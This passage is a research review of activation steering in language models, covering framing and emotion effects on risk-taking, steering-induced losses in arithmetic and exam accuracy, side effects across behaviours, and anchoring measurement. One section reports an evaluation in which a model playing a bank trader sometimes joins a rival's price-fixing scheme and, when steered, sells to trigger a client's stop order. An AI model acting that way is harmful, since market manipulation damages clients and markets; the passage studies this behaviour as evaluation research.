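Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (*Sparks of Rationality*, 2026) tested how emotions affect risk-taking in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They varied the value of a gamble relative to a sure amount and fitted a curve to the model's choices. When no emotion was induced, the model almost always took the better option, so its choices switched sharply where the two were equal in value.

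The experiments induced emotions in two ways, by prompting and by steering. A prompt that induced fear made the model almost stop gambling, even when the gamble was clearly the better deal. A prompt that induced anger made it take gambles worth less than the sure amount. Steering with a fear vector also made the model more cautious, but the effect was smaller and grew gradually with α. The steered model still gambled more as the gamble became more valuable.

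Fear steering also made the model underweight small and moderate chances of winning and value each extra dollar less than the one before. The unsteered model had shown little loss aversion in coin tosses that could win or lose money. With the fear vector added, it accepted a possible loss only if the toss offered some extra gain. The equivalent prompt made it reject every toss, so its loss aversion could not be estimated.

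Prompting results can't substitute for steering results, because the two methods sometimes have opposite effects. When Tak and colleagues offered a model one bet with known odds and another with unknown odds, a sad prompt slightly increased its preference for known odds, while a sadness vector reduced it. Both methods also made the model's choices slightly less consistent, and the inconsistency grew with the strength of the emotion. For example, the model more often broke the rule that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C.

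This means that any vector that picks up emotion along with wording could plausibly change risk attitudes as a side effect, but it doesn't show that framing vectors usually pick up emotion.

### Directions that failed to control the choice

People often take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after they sell the shares and realise the loss. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They built a direction at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts, one describing a realised outcome and the other a paper one. Activations along this direction also separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts.

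Steering along the direction between "realised" and "paper" did not control the model's bets. Walsh and Barkett tried five steering strengths while the model chose wagers of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and the median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "realised" or the opposite way, towards "paper". In the unsteered model, wagers were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the signal along this direction. That difference fell to 5 francs after they accounted for features of the prompts, such as the topic and the amount of money involved.

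The failure may be due more to this intervention than to the representation. When the researchers asked the model to classify outcomes directly, steering towards "realised" raised the share it called realised only from 14% to 20%. An edit that barely changes direct answers about realised outcomes is unlikely to change a wager that depends on them indirectly. At α = −50, about a third of the answers also broke the task's requirement to give exactly two numbers. The researchers edited only the last token at one layer, and a direction from another layer, or an edit at every token, might have worked.

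In *Framing Effects and Internal State Interventions on Collusive Behavior*, a working manuscript on an evaluation still in progress, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B play a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on a real price-fixing case. A trader from another bank, UBS, repeatedly asked for help moving the price. The model traded in the requested direction on 3 of 60 occasions (5%) when the requests were neutral, and on 15 of 60 (25%) when the UBS trader added a remark about losses, such as "If it stays up here, we're both underwater". With remarks about gains, the rate was 10%, which was not significantly different from the rate with neutral wording.

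The remarks add content to the neutral request, so this is not strictly gain-loss framing. Joining a price-fixing scheme also depends on more than risk attitude. The effect did not appear in Ministral 3 14B, which agreed to 27% of neutral requests and 23% of loss-framed ones. But the experiment did test the result of subtracting a direction associated with losses.

Margolin computed a direction by subtracting the agent's activations after a neutral request from those after a loss-framed request at the same point in the simulation. Margolin recorded in advance the prediction that adding this direction at layer 12 would make the agent more likely to go along with the request, and that subtracting it from agents given loss-framed requests would make them less likely to. Instead, compared with random directions, adding it lowered the probability of going along by 6.4 percentage points, and subtracting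 it raised the probability by 9.2 points.

Here, subtracting a framing direction made the behaviour that the framing encouraged more likely, even though subtraction is the standard way to remove a framing effect. Torop and colleagues found similar inverted vectors.

A direction that Margolin built from decisions did work. It was the average layer 24 activation of agents that went along with UBS minus that of agents that refused. Adding it raised the probability of going along by 14 percentage points more than random directions did, and subtracting it from loss-framed agents lowered the probability by 6 points. These figures are less reliable than they look because one noisy dimension made up most of the vector in half the tests, so the random vectors pushed the remaining dimensions about three times as hard as the decision vector did.

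One reason the framing direction failed may be that most of the framing effect had built up over the conversation.

| Earlier conversation | Latest request | Probability of going along |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 18.3% |
| Neutral | Loss-framed | 29.7% |
| Loss-framed | Neutral | 43.5% |
| Loss-framed | Loss-framed | 46.0% |

An edit that cancels the latest remark would leave the earlier ones in the transcript, along with the agent's replies to them. Those replies also affect whether the agent goes along. In a related experiment, replacing all the agent's earlier chat messages with scripted agreement raised the probability that it went along by 14.6 points.

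The framing direction did have some effect when it came from requests that blamed the agent as well as mentioning losses. While the agent read neutral requests, Margolin added the activation difference that the blaming requests had produced. At layer 16, this raised the probability of going along with a request from 36% to 50%, about as much as the blaming words did. But Margolin found that layer by searching through 20 layers. Over whole simulations, the agent went along with 13% of requests, compared with 5% without the edit and 33% with the actual words.

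In another experiment, Margolin steered an agent with directions computed from activations on documents full of emotional phrases, such as "We lost everything". Adding the loss or blame direction throughout a simulation made the agent refuse all 60 requests, 30 with each direction. These emotional directions were almost perpendicular to the framing direction, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.05, so the refusals are little evidence of what subtracting the framing direction would do. The low cosines also count against the idea that the framing direction mostly represented emotion.

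The emotional vectors did show that a test on single questions can mislead. In a separate simulation, UBS directly asked the agent to sell enough silver to set off a client's automatic sell order. When Margolin switched on one of four emotional vectors for that moment only, the agent sold in 37 of 40 replies, compared with 1 of 10 without steering. So the agent complied when Margolin applied the loss vector once, but refused when the vector was on for a whole simulation. The agent's earlier refusals, which stayed in its transcript, may explain the difference.

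These results suggest that framing effects are hard to correct with a steering vector. A vector built from gain-worded and loss-worded prompts may not change the model's choices, or may change them in the wrong way. A vector built from the model's choices is more likely to work, but it is the difference between activations before a gamble and activations before a sure thing, so it captures risk attitude. Subtracting it on every prompt would make the model more cautious under both wordings, as in the earlier log-odds example, and probably in unframed choices too.

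A better contrast might compare prompts where the wording changed the model's choice with prompts where it did not, keeping the number of gambles equal in the two groups. The vector would then be less likely to push the model toward or away from gambling in general. None of these studies tried this contrast on framing.

### A shifted criterion or worse discrimination

A model that gambles less after steering may have become more cautious or worse at recognising good gambles. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with the criterion c and the sensitivity d′, which Zhou calls discrimination. To apply it here, we can call a gamble good if it is worth more on average than the sure option, and bad if it is worth less. A cautious model has a high criterion and turns down many gambles of both kinds, while a model with poor discrimination accepts good and bad gambles at similar rates.

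The invented figures below show a model before steering and after three possible corrections. Each cell gives the share of good gambles the model accepts, followed by the share of bad ones.

| | Gain wording | Loss wording | No framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 69%, 7% | 93%, 31% | 84%, 16% |
| Only the framing effect removed | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% |
| Framing effect removed, higher criterion | 50%, 2% | 50%, 2% | 50%, 2% |
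| Framing effect removed, worse discrimination | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |

All three corrections reduce the framing gap to zero. The higher criterion is visible in the unframed choices, where the model now turns down half of the good gambles. The loss of discrimination is harder to spot because, if good and bad gambles are equally common, that model still accepts 50% of unframed gambles, as it did before steering, even though d′ has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Detecting this loss requires comparing the model's choices on good and bad gambles, which is impossible with the standard disease problem because its two options always have the same expected value.

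In Zhou's earthquake-damage experiment, adding a fear direction mostly moved the criterion, the model's threshold for flagging a building. Subtracting the direction stopped the model from flagging any buildings. Neither a random vector nor a happiness vector had a significant effect. Giving the unsteered model accurate descriptions of the buildings improved its discrimination in a way that adding fear did not, raising d′ from 1.52 to 2.42 while the criterion stayed high.

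Steering with the fear vector still did better than lowering the threshold on the model's output, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the final answer. Zhou adjusted the unsteered model's threshold until it flagged 38 buildings, the same number as the steered model. The unsteered model's d′ was then 0.53, compared with 1.03 for the steered model.

The criterion can shift because steering changes how the model describes the evidence, even if it applies the same standard. In Zhou's experiment, the model first described the photographs and then graded the building from its description. Steering only the description step produced 94% of the full effect, so most of the change came from the descriptions. A framing vector could similarly work by raising the model's estimate of the danger in a gamble before it compares the options.

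Chen and colleagues weakened a feature for positive sentiment in a model that classified company news as good or bad for the share price. The model then called fewer items good, and those it still called good were associated with larger average returns. A stricter threshold for calling news good could produce this result even if the model got no better at telling good news from bad, because the doubtful items drop out first.

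### Testing unframed choices after steering against framing

Margolin's experiment comes closest to providing the missing measurement. Steering along the loss direction did not change the agent's opening order, which involved no request from UBS. But an order for silver has no stated odds and no guaranteed alternative, so this result is weak evidence about risk attitude.

A proper test would start with a vector that demonstrably reduces the framing gap on problems that played no part in building it. The researchers would then give the steered and unsteered models three kinds of choice:

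- framing problems in gain and loss wording, to confirm that the gap has closed
- the same problems with both sides stated, such as "200 units survive and 400 are lost"
- ordinary lotteries, with gambles that range from clearly bad to clearly good.

Fan and colleagues' lottery would suit the last group. Suppose a model chooses between a sure 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a larger prize. The unsteered model takes the gamble half the time when the prize is 110 tokens, and the steered model does so only when the prize is 140. The gamble's average payoff is 55 tokens in the first case and 70 in the second, so steering has raised the premium the model requires for taking the risk from 5 tokens to 20. As before, a flatter curve would mean less sensitivity to the payoffs. The lotteries should include losses as well as gains, since steering could affect the two differently.

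The test needs the same safeguards as the earlier ones: random vectors of equal length, swapped option letters and a count of unusable answers. It also needs a vector known to change risk-taking, such as one built from the model's own choices. If that vector has no measurable effect on the lottery choices, then finding no change after steering against framing is very weak evidence that risk attitudes stayed the same. Walsh and Barkett's null result is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

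The sample has to be large enough to rule out a change that matters. If a model gambles about half the time, it takes roughly 770 independent answers with steering and 770 without to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points. Researchers need fewer answers if they read the probability of each option directly. They should decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, since a small study could easily find no significant difference even when steering has changed the model's choices.

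The test needs a second task because the effects in Kocielnik and colleagues' study hardly carried over from one game to another. For models that act over long periods, the test should also include whole conversations in which the model sees its own earlier choices.

Reporting the framing gap and the unframed crossing point at every steering strength would be most useful. A vector might close half the gap before it noticeably affects unframed gambles, and close the rest only by making the model much more cautious. In that case, the weaker setting would probably be better.

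## Damage to arithmetic and other abilities

Steering can lower a model's scores on tests unrelated to the behaviour it targets. The reported losses range from almost nothing to more than half of a model's correct answers, depending on the strength of the edit, the layer, the model and the test. Nearly all of this evidence comes from vectors for traits such as honesty or humour. None of the experiments described here steered a model against anchoring and then checked its numerical estimates, so the evidence on estimation is indirect and comes from tests of arithmetic and general knowledge.

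### Arithmetic errors and formatting errors

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, tested arithmetic after rotating a model's activations instead of adding a vector to them. They chose a plane in activation space that contains a direction for refusing requests, and rotated the part of each activation in this plane to a set angle. Rotation keeps an activation's length the same, so it avoids the problem of a long steering vector shrinking everything else. For the ability tests, they used a version that rotates only activations already pointing towards refusal.

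Vu and Nguyen tested steering angles around the full circle in steps of 10°, running six short benchmarks at each angle with 100 questions per benchmark. One was a short version of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Most of the models, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, kept their scores at every angle, and some scores rose slightly. But Qwen2.5-3B did worse on all six benchmarks between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen suggest that several features share the plane of rotation in this small model, so rotating one disturbs the others.

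Some of Qwen's apparent loss in arithmetic came from a change in answer format. The researchers graded GSM8K with a strict score, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, and a flexible score, which takes the last number in the response. The steered model often reached the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so its strict score fell much further than its flexible one. A formatting failure still matters if software has to read the answer. However, a clearer instruction might fix the format, while it would not restore lost arithmetic skill.

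Flexible scoring, which takes the last number in an answer, would also cause errors in a test of anchoring. Suppose a model is given an anchor of 2,500 and answers, "Norway has about 1,200 fjords, well below 2,500." The flexible score would record its estimate as 2,500. If steering made the model more likely to mention an anchor in order to dismiss it, anchoring would appear to get worse when it had improved. Asking for the estimate in a separate field and reading a sample of the failures would catch both kinds of error.

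*CogBias* also included GSM8K, but its results don't isolate what the judgement vector did to Qwen's arithmetic.

### Exam accuracy and coherence

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found large losses when it tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, on two Llama models. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets new values for those features. The paper tested 14 requests, from being concise to being misleading.

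The steered models then answered 171 questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, with three questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects, which include law, medicine and mathematics. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and another language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model | Intervention | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
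|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Steering | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Steering lowered the smaller model's score by 17.8 points and the larger model's by 12.1. The paper's abstract reports larger drops because it compares steering with prompting, which scored slightly higher than no intervention. Prompting looks much safer in this table, but it also changed the behaviour much less, and hardly at all in the larger model. A fair comparison would need a prompt and a steering strength that change the behaviour by the same amount.

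The damage varied greatly between requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 61% when steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive, which is close to its normal score. It scored 32% when steered to be humorous and 25%, no better than guessing, when steered to be "educational and accessible", even though an educational style seems to suit an exam. How compatible a request sounds with a task therefore does not reliably predict the damage, so a vector meant to make estimates more careful could still make them worse.

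Sprejer and colleagues also found that less coherent responses were less often correct. The least coherent responses were right 30–35% of the time and the most coherent 70–90%, depending on the model. The correlation between coherence and correctness across individual responses was about 0.30 in both models. The researchers conclude that steering disrupts the reasoning as well as the wording.

The scoring rule explains part of this link, because a response counted as wrong if it lacked the tag marking the final answer, and incoherent responses often lacked it. Hard questions could also produce responses that are both muddled and wrong, with or without steering. But 10–30% of fully coherent responses were also wrong, which is the more useful finding for numerical work. A steered model could give a fluent, well-organised explanation for a bad estimate, and a coherence check would not catch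 it.

The experiment used only Auto Steer's default strength, which is what most users would get. Weaker steering might have changed the behaviour with less damage to other abilities, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What separates small losses from large ones

Steering need not cost this much. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, lost almost nothing on MMLU with one method and vector, and a great deal with others. They gave Llama-3.3-70B instructions to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They compared three kinds of edit:

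- a fixed vector, which adds the same amount to every token
- target projection, which uses a classifier to find tokens on the wrong side of a boundary and moves each of them to a set point well past it
- mirror projection, which moves the same tokens by an amount proportional to their distance from the boundary.

They then measured MMLU under the same steering. The unsteered model scored 82.2%.

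| Edit | Trait | Trait score (unsteered → steered) | Coherence | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Honesty | 24 → 75 | 89 | about −13 |
| Target projection | Honesty | 24 → 77 | 87 | −16.4 |
| Mirror projection | Honesty | 24 → 62 | 89 | −3.3 |
| Fixed vector | Compassion | 25 → 78 | 87 | about −7 |
| Target projection | Compassion | 25 → 75 | 91 | −3.9 |
| Mirror projection | Compassion | 25 → 71 | 95 | −0.1 |

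Mirror projection did the least damage, partly because it changed the trait less. However, on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, it scored 75.5%, compared with 77.1% for the fixed vector and 53.6% without steering, and its loss on MMLU was about a quarter of the fixed vector's.

Target projection with the honesty vector did poorly in Llama because it moved harmless tokens a long way. In Llama, the tokens of ordinary exam questions lie near or below the classifier's boundary, although nothing about them is dishonest. If the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 10, target projection moves a token at −0.2 by 10.2 units, while a simple reflection across the boundary moves it by 0.4. The same method and trait did not have this problem in Qwen3.6-27B.

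Anyone using a selective method against anchoring could check for this in advance by running ordinary numerical questions with no anchor through the model and counting how many activations fall on the "anchored" side of the boundary. If many do, the edit will disturb estimates that needed no correction.

When Herbster and colleagues raised the strength of the fixed compassion vector beyond its best setting, MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing. The projection methods worked across a wider range of strengths.

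Small changes in the layer used for steering can also do damage. The fixed compassion vector worked best at layer 29 of 80, but at high strengths, steering beyond layer 30 made the text much less coherent. In Qwen, the best layer was the 32nd of 64, so a setting that is safe in one model may not be safe in another.

There is some evidence that larger models withstand steering better. Auto Steer did less damage to the 70-billion-parameter Llama than to the 8-billion one, although its default strength may have steered the smaller model more strongly. The model that lost accuracy in Vu and Nguyen's experiment had only 3 billion parameters, but a Llama model of the same size kept its scores, so size alone is not enough to predict the damage.

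The amount of damage a study finds can depend on its choice of benchmark. MMLU was the most sensitive of the three ability tests that Herbster and colleagues used, and the other two rate conversations and open-ended answers. A study that measured only whether steered responses were still helpful could report much less damage than one that counted correct answers.

Coherence was again a poor substitute for an ability test. With the honesty vector, the fixed vector and mirror projection both scored 89 for coherence, but one lost about 13 points on MMLU and the other lost 3.3. The researchers accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, yet one accepted setting lost 16 points.

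Damage can also build up over a conversation. With the fixed compassion vector, coherence declined over ten turns, and the share of four-word sequences repeated within a single response rose from about 4% to 18%. Mirror projection stayed stable. Steering that would spoil a long analysis may therefore seem harmless when the model answers a single question with a number.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

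Researchers usually look for side effects on a few tests of their own choosing, so they can miss changes elsewhere. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked more systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to writing secure code, and measured how steering each behaviour changed all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

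For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of strengths at which the text remained fluent. They tried five strengths within that range on 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of each score against steering strength gave one entry in a matrix, with rows for steered behaviours and columns for measured ones. This took about 128,000 responses per model. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and the researchers studied the side effects of those.

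On average, a successful vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points. In a small control test, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. The text was still fluent at these strengths, so a general breakdown of the model cannot explain the side effects.

About 64% of the variation in the matrix lay along a single axis, from long answers with examples and suggestions to short, minimal ones. If a vector against a cognitive bias also makes answers shorter, the model may leave out the intermediate steps that help it with arithmetic. Reporting response length would show whether this has happened.

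Side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In the toy model, this is possible because the effect of vector A on behaviour B depends on the overlap between A's vector and B's readout, while the reverse effect depends on the overlap between B's vector and A's readout, which can have a different sign.

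This undermines a common safety check, which computes the cosine similarity between two steering vectors and treats a low value as a sign of little interference. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot predict when two vectors have opposite effects on each other's behaviours. Even the best version of the check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit. An anti-anchoring vector could therefore be nearly perpendicular to a risk-taking vector and still change risk attitude.

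Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects without running the steered model:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered responses, and record the activations at the layer to be steered and at a later one.
2. For each behaviour, fit a linear detector r that predicts its score from the later activations.
3. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. For a steering vector v, calculate Wv, the predicted change at the later layer. The forecast for each behaviour is r·(Wv).

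The forecasts were useful but rough. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine similarity. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would have reached only about 0.8 to 0.9. For the 10% of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the method got the direction right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Cosine similarity got it right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the difference was not statistically clear. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time.

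The forecasts were worse at identifying the largest side effects. Some behaviours respond to almost any vector, and a list of those behaviours identified more of the large effects than the forecasts did, but making that list requires measuring many other vectors first. For now, forecasts are more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding which tests to skip.

One of the 67 behaviours, "quantitative caution", comes close to numerical estimation. It covers whether a model gives ranges and flags uncertainty instead of giving falsely precise figures. It doesn't measure whether the figures are right, so a steered model could score better by putting a wide range around a worse estimate. Researchers could train one of the linear detectors to predict the size of a model's error on numerical questions. The same calculation would then give some warning of damage to estimation before anyone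 steered the model.

### Weighting directions by how much the model uses them

A different response to side effects is to change the edit so that it disturbs other abilities less. Nguyen and colleagues start by giving each possible edit a cost. Let h be an activation before steering and x the activation afterwards. If the model uses some other direction f, steering changes the reading along f by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all such directions gives

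cost = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h),

where Σ is a matrix that records how expensive it is to move in each direction.

Nobody can list every direction that a model uses, so the researchers estimate Σ from the model's activations on a sample of text. They multiply each activation vector by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices. The penalty for moving one unit along a direction is then the average squared activation along it, so it is larger for directions that the text activates often or strongly. Unlike a separate weight for each feature, the matrix also captures which features tend to be active together.

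Suppose, for example, that activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with an average squared activation of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Moving an activation by 2 units along the first dimension gives a penalty of 2² × 9 = 36. This is nine times the penalty for moving it the same distance along the second, which is 2² × 1 = 4.

Now suppose that a bias depends on the sum of the two numbers, and the aim is to lower that sum by 2. The shortest edit takes 1 from each number and does 9 + 1 = 10 units of damage. Taking 0.2 from the first and 1.8 from the second is a longer edit, but it does only 3.6 units of damage, the least possible. COAST, the paper's method, performs this kind of search in thousands of dimensions. It also keeps the activation's length fixed. The example omits this condition because, in two dimensions, it would leave at most two possible end points.

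Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B at various strengths with COAST and with ordinary vector addition, and compared the average weighted size of the shift with accuracy on six benchmarks. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark, including GSM8K. But stronger steering both increases the weighted size and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the shift's size would show a negative correlation. The case for the weighting depends on whether it predicts accuracy better than the plain length of the shift.

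A comparison with ordinary rotation tests the weighting more directly, because COAST reduces to rotation when it weights every direction equally. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher on GSM8K in all four models tested. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks differed by at most about 0.3 points either way. GSM8K was the only benchmark on which COAST did better in every model. This is encouraging for arithmetic, but the gains are small, each benchmark had only 100 questions, and the vectors controlled refusal rather than a cognitive bias.

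The weighting could even make estimation worse if Σ is computed from the wrong text. A direction that matters a great deal for numbers may be nearly inactive in ordinary prose, and the method would then penalize edits along it only lightly. Suppose the second dimension in the example is such a direction, with an average squared activation of 25 in numerical text instead of 1.

| Edit (all lower the sum by 2) | Amount taken from each number | Cost in ordinary text | Cost in numerical text |
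|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1 and 1 | 10 | 34 |
| Cheapest in ordinary text | 0.2 and 1.8 | 3.6 | 81 |
| Cheapest in numerical text | 1.47 and 0.53 | 20 | 26 |

In numerical text, the edit that looked best in ordinary text does more than twice as much damage as the shortest edit. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by letting users compute Σ from text that suits the task. For steering against anchoring, that text should therefore include many estimates and calculations.

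No weighting helps if the model uses the same direction for the bias and for a valuable skill. Even the least harmful edit may then do too much damage.

### Why benchmark averages can miss worse estimates

Steering could make a model's estimates much worse without changing its MMLU score. Suppose a model correctly estimates a quantity at 100, and steering then makes it halve every estimate. If a multiple-choice question offers 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the model will probably still choose 100, because its new estimate of 50 is half of 100 but five times 10. If asked for the number itself, however, it would give an answer that is 50% too low.

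Averaging across subjects also hides damage. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of questions from 57 subjects, five of them mathematical, and accuracy in those five falls by 20 points. The overall score falls by less than 2 points, which most researchers would call a small loss. A modest gain in other subjects, perhaps from a change in answer format, could cancel it.

GSM8K is closer to the skill in question, but its problems supply the numbers needed and have exact answers. Estimating the number of fjords in Norway requires a sense of how large the quantity is likely to be, and the prompt may contain nothing to calculate from. A model could lose some of that sense of scale and still multiply correctly, or the reverse.

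The gap is a particular problem for anchoring because damage to estimation can look like a successful correction. In the earlier fjord example, the median answer before steering was 1,000 after the low anchor and 1,600 after the high one, for an anchoring index of 0.30. If steering halves every answer, the medians become 500 and 800 and the index falls to 0.15. Half of the bias seems to be gone, but the high-anchor median is still 1.6 times the low-anchor median.

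A direct test would be to give the steered and unsteered models open-ended numerical questions with known answers and no anchors. The fjord and pelican questions could work if the researchers removed the anchors and used reliable reference figures. The questions should cover quantities from small fractions to billions, since a vector could affect some sizes more than others.

Estimates can be scored by the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value, which treats double the true value and half of it as equally wrong. The average score shows whether steering has pushed estimates up or down, and the spread shows whether they have become less reliable. Measuring anchoring on the same logarithmic scale would avoid the false improvement in the fjord example, because halving every answer leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

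## Telling informative numbers from irrelevant ones

A model that estimates the cost of repairing a roof should give no weight to a number drawn at random and a lot of weight to a contractor's quote. An anchoring test that uses only random numbers can't show whether steering has also made the model ignore the quote.

### A separate index for each source

Jhang measures anchoring on a logarithmic scale, with one index for irrelevant numbers and another for informative ones:

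AI = [ln(estimate after the high number) − ln(estimate after the low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)].

The difference between the two indices is the source selectivity:

S = AI(informative) − AI(irrelevant).

In this invented example, the true answer is 600 and the two numbers are 400 and 900.

| | Source | Estimate after 400 | Estimate after 900 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | Random generator | 540 | 660 | 0.25 |
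| Before steering | Reliable reference | 450 | 800 | 0.71 |
| After steering | Random generator | 590 | 610 | 0.04 |
| After steering | Reliable reference | 540 | 660 | 0.25 |

The denominator is ln(900/400) = 0.811 in every row. Before steering, the random number moves the estimate by ln(660/540) = 0.201, so its index is 0.201/0.811 = 0.25. The reliable number moves it by ln(800/450) = 0.575, for an index of 0.71, and S is 0.46. Steering removes 83% of the response to the random number but also 65% of the response to the reliable one, and S falls to 0.21.

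S is hard to interpret without the two indices behind it. It is zero for a model that copies every number, for a model that ignores every number, and for a model that already knows the answer. It can also stay the same while the model becomes less responsive to good evidence. If the index for the reliable source falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the other falls from 0.2 to 0, S stays at 0.4, though the model responds a third less to the reliable source.

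### The same number from a random generator and a reliable source

Jhang's anchoring experiment used 50 questions with verifiable answers, 30 from the dataset that Huang, Bie and colleagues built and 20 that Jhang wrote. For each question, Jhang used a high number, 1.5 times the true answer, and a low number, the true answer divided by 1.5. Each number was presented once as random and once as reliable, and the random version also asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the number. Each question also had a version with no number.

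The models answered every version in two formats. In the direct format they gave one number. In the other they gave five estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. This made ten calls per question, or 500 for each of six model settings: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 hardly responded to the random number in the direct format. The answer format made a large difference for two of the other models, but in opposite directions. The ratios in the table, calculated from the index, show how many times larger the typical estimate was after the high number than after the low one.

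| Model | Irrelevant index, one estimate | Ratio | Irrelevant index, five estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 2.15 | 0.338 | 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 1.03 | 0.197 | 1.17 |

Qwen3-8B more or less repeated the random number when it gave a single estimate. Asking for five estimates removed about two-thirds of this anchoring. In gpt-oss-120b, the same request seems to have created some anchoring where there had been almost none. Jhang presents these figures as descriptive. The formal tests found no reliable anchoring to random numbers in Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b in the direct format, and no reliable effect of the format in Sonnet 5.5.

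Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because a trial run suggested that the models knew too many of the answers. A model that knows the answer may rightly ignore both numbers, including the one from the reliable source, which is always off by a factor of 1.5. S therefore measures whether a model responds to how the prompt describes the source, not whether its estimates are accurate.

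In a steering test with this design, a model that stopped using the "reliable" figure would often become more accurate on these questions, because that figure is never right. A test for collateral damage needs some reliable figures that are correct, on questions the model can't answer from memory. It should also give both versions the same higher-or-lower question, so that only the source differs.

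Other experiments in the same paper show a debiasing method weakening the response to good evidence. In one, Jhang told the models that a particular outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was. The sensible answer is close to 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five weighted estimates moved its answers 10.7 percentage points further from 100%. Part of this shift could be arithmetic, because no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five lowers their average. Sonnet 5.5's answers moved 4.2 points closer to 100%.

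In another experiment, the models judged which of two options was better for someone. They were sometimes told that one option was the current arrangement, assigned at random, and sometimes that an independent adviser had recommended it after reviewing the person's circumstances. The advice had a large effect, as it should. Asking for five estimates reduced that effect in gpt-oss-120b and both Gemini settings. In gpt-oss-120b, then, the five-estimate format, which was meant to improve judgement, increased the influence of random numbers, reduced the influence of informed advice and made the model less likely to accept a stated fact.

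### When the number is all the model has

Public facts make poor test questions for models that have memorised them, but replacing them with invented facts causes a different problem. Bose tested gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge quantities and on invented commodities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for the real quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented ones. Stating in the prompt that the study was about anchoring made little difference.

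Bose points out that the high index may not be a bias. If the model knows nothing about a quantity and the prompt contains one number, using that number may be the best it can do. A steering vector that brought the index down to 0.3 would look successful on this test, but the model would have no other information on which to base the rest of its estimate. Unlike people, the model had no middle range in which it partly relied on the anchor because it partly knew the answer. Bose suggests using questions with graded levels of knowledge to separate bias from sensible use of evidence.

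A model's resistance to anchors depends on its confidence as well as its knowledge. Owusu and Feldman (2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama and Qwen models and found that more confident models were less susceptible to anchors, and that confidently wrong models resisted them as well as accurate ones did. Steering could therefore lower an anchoring index simply by making a model more confident in its first guess, which would probably also make it slower to accept a correction.

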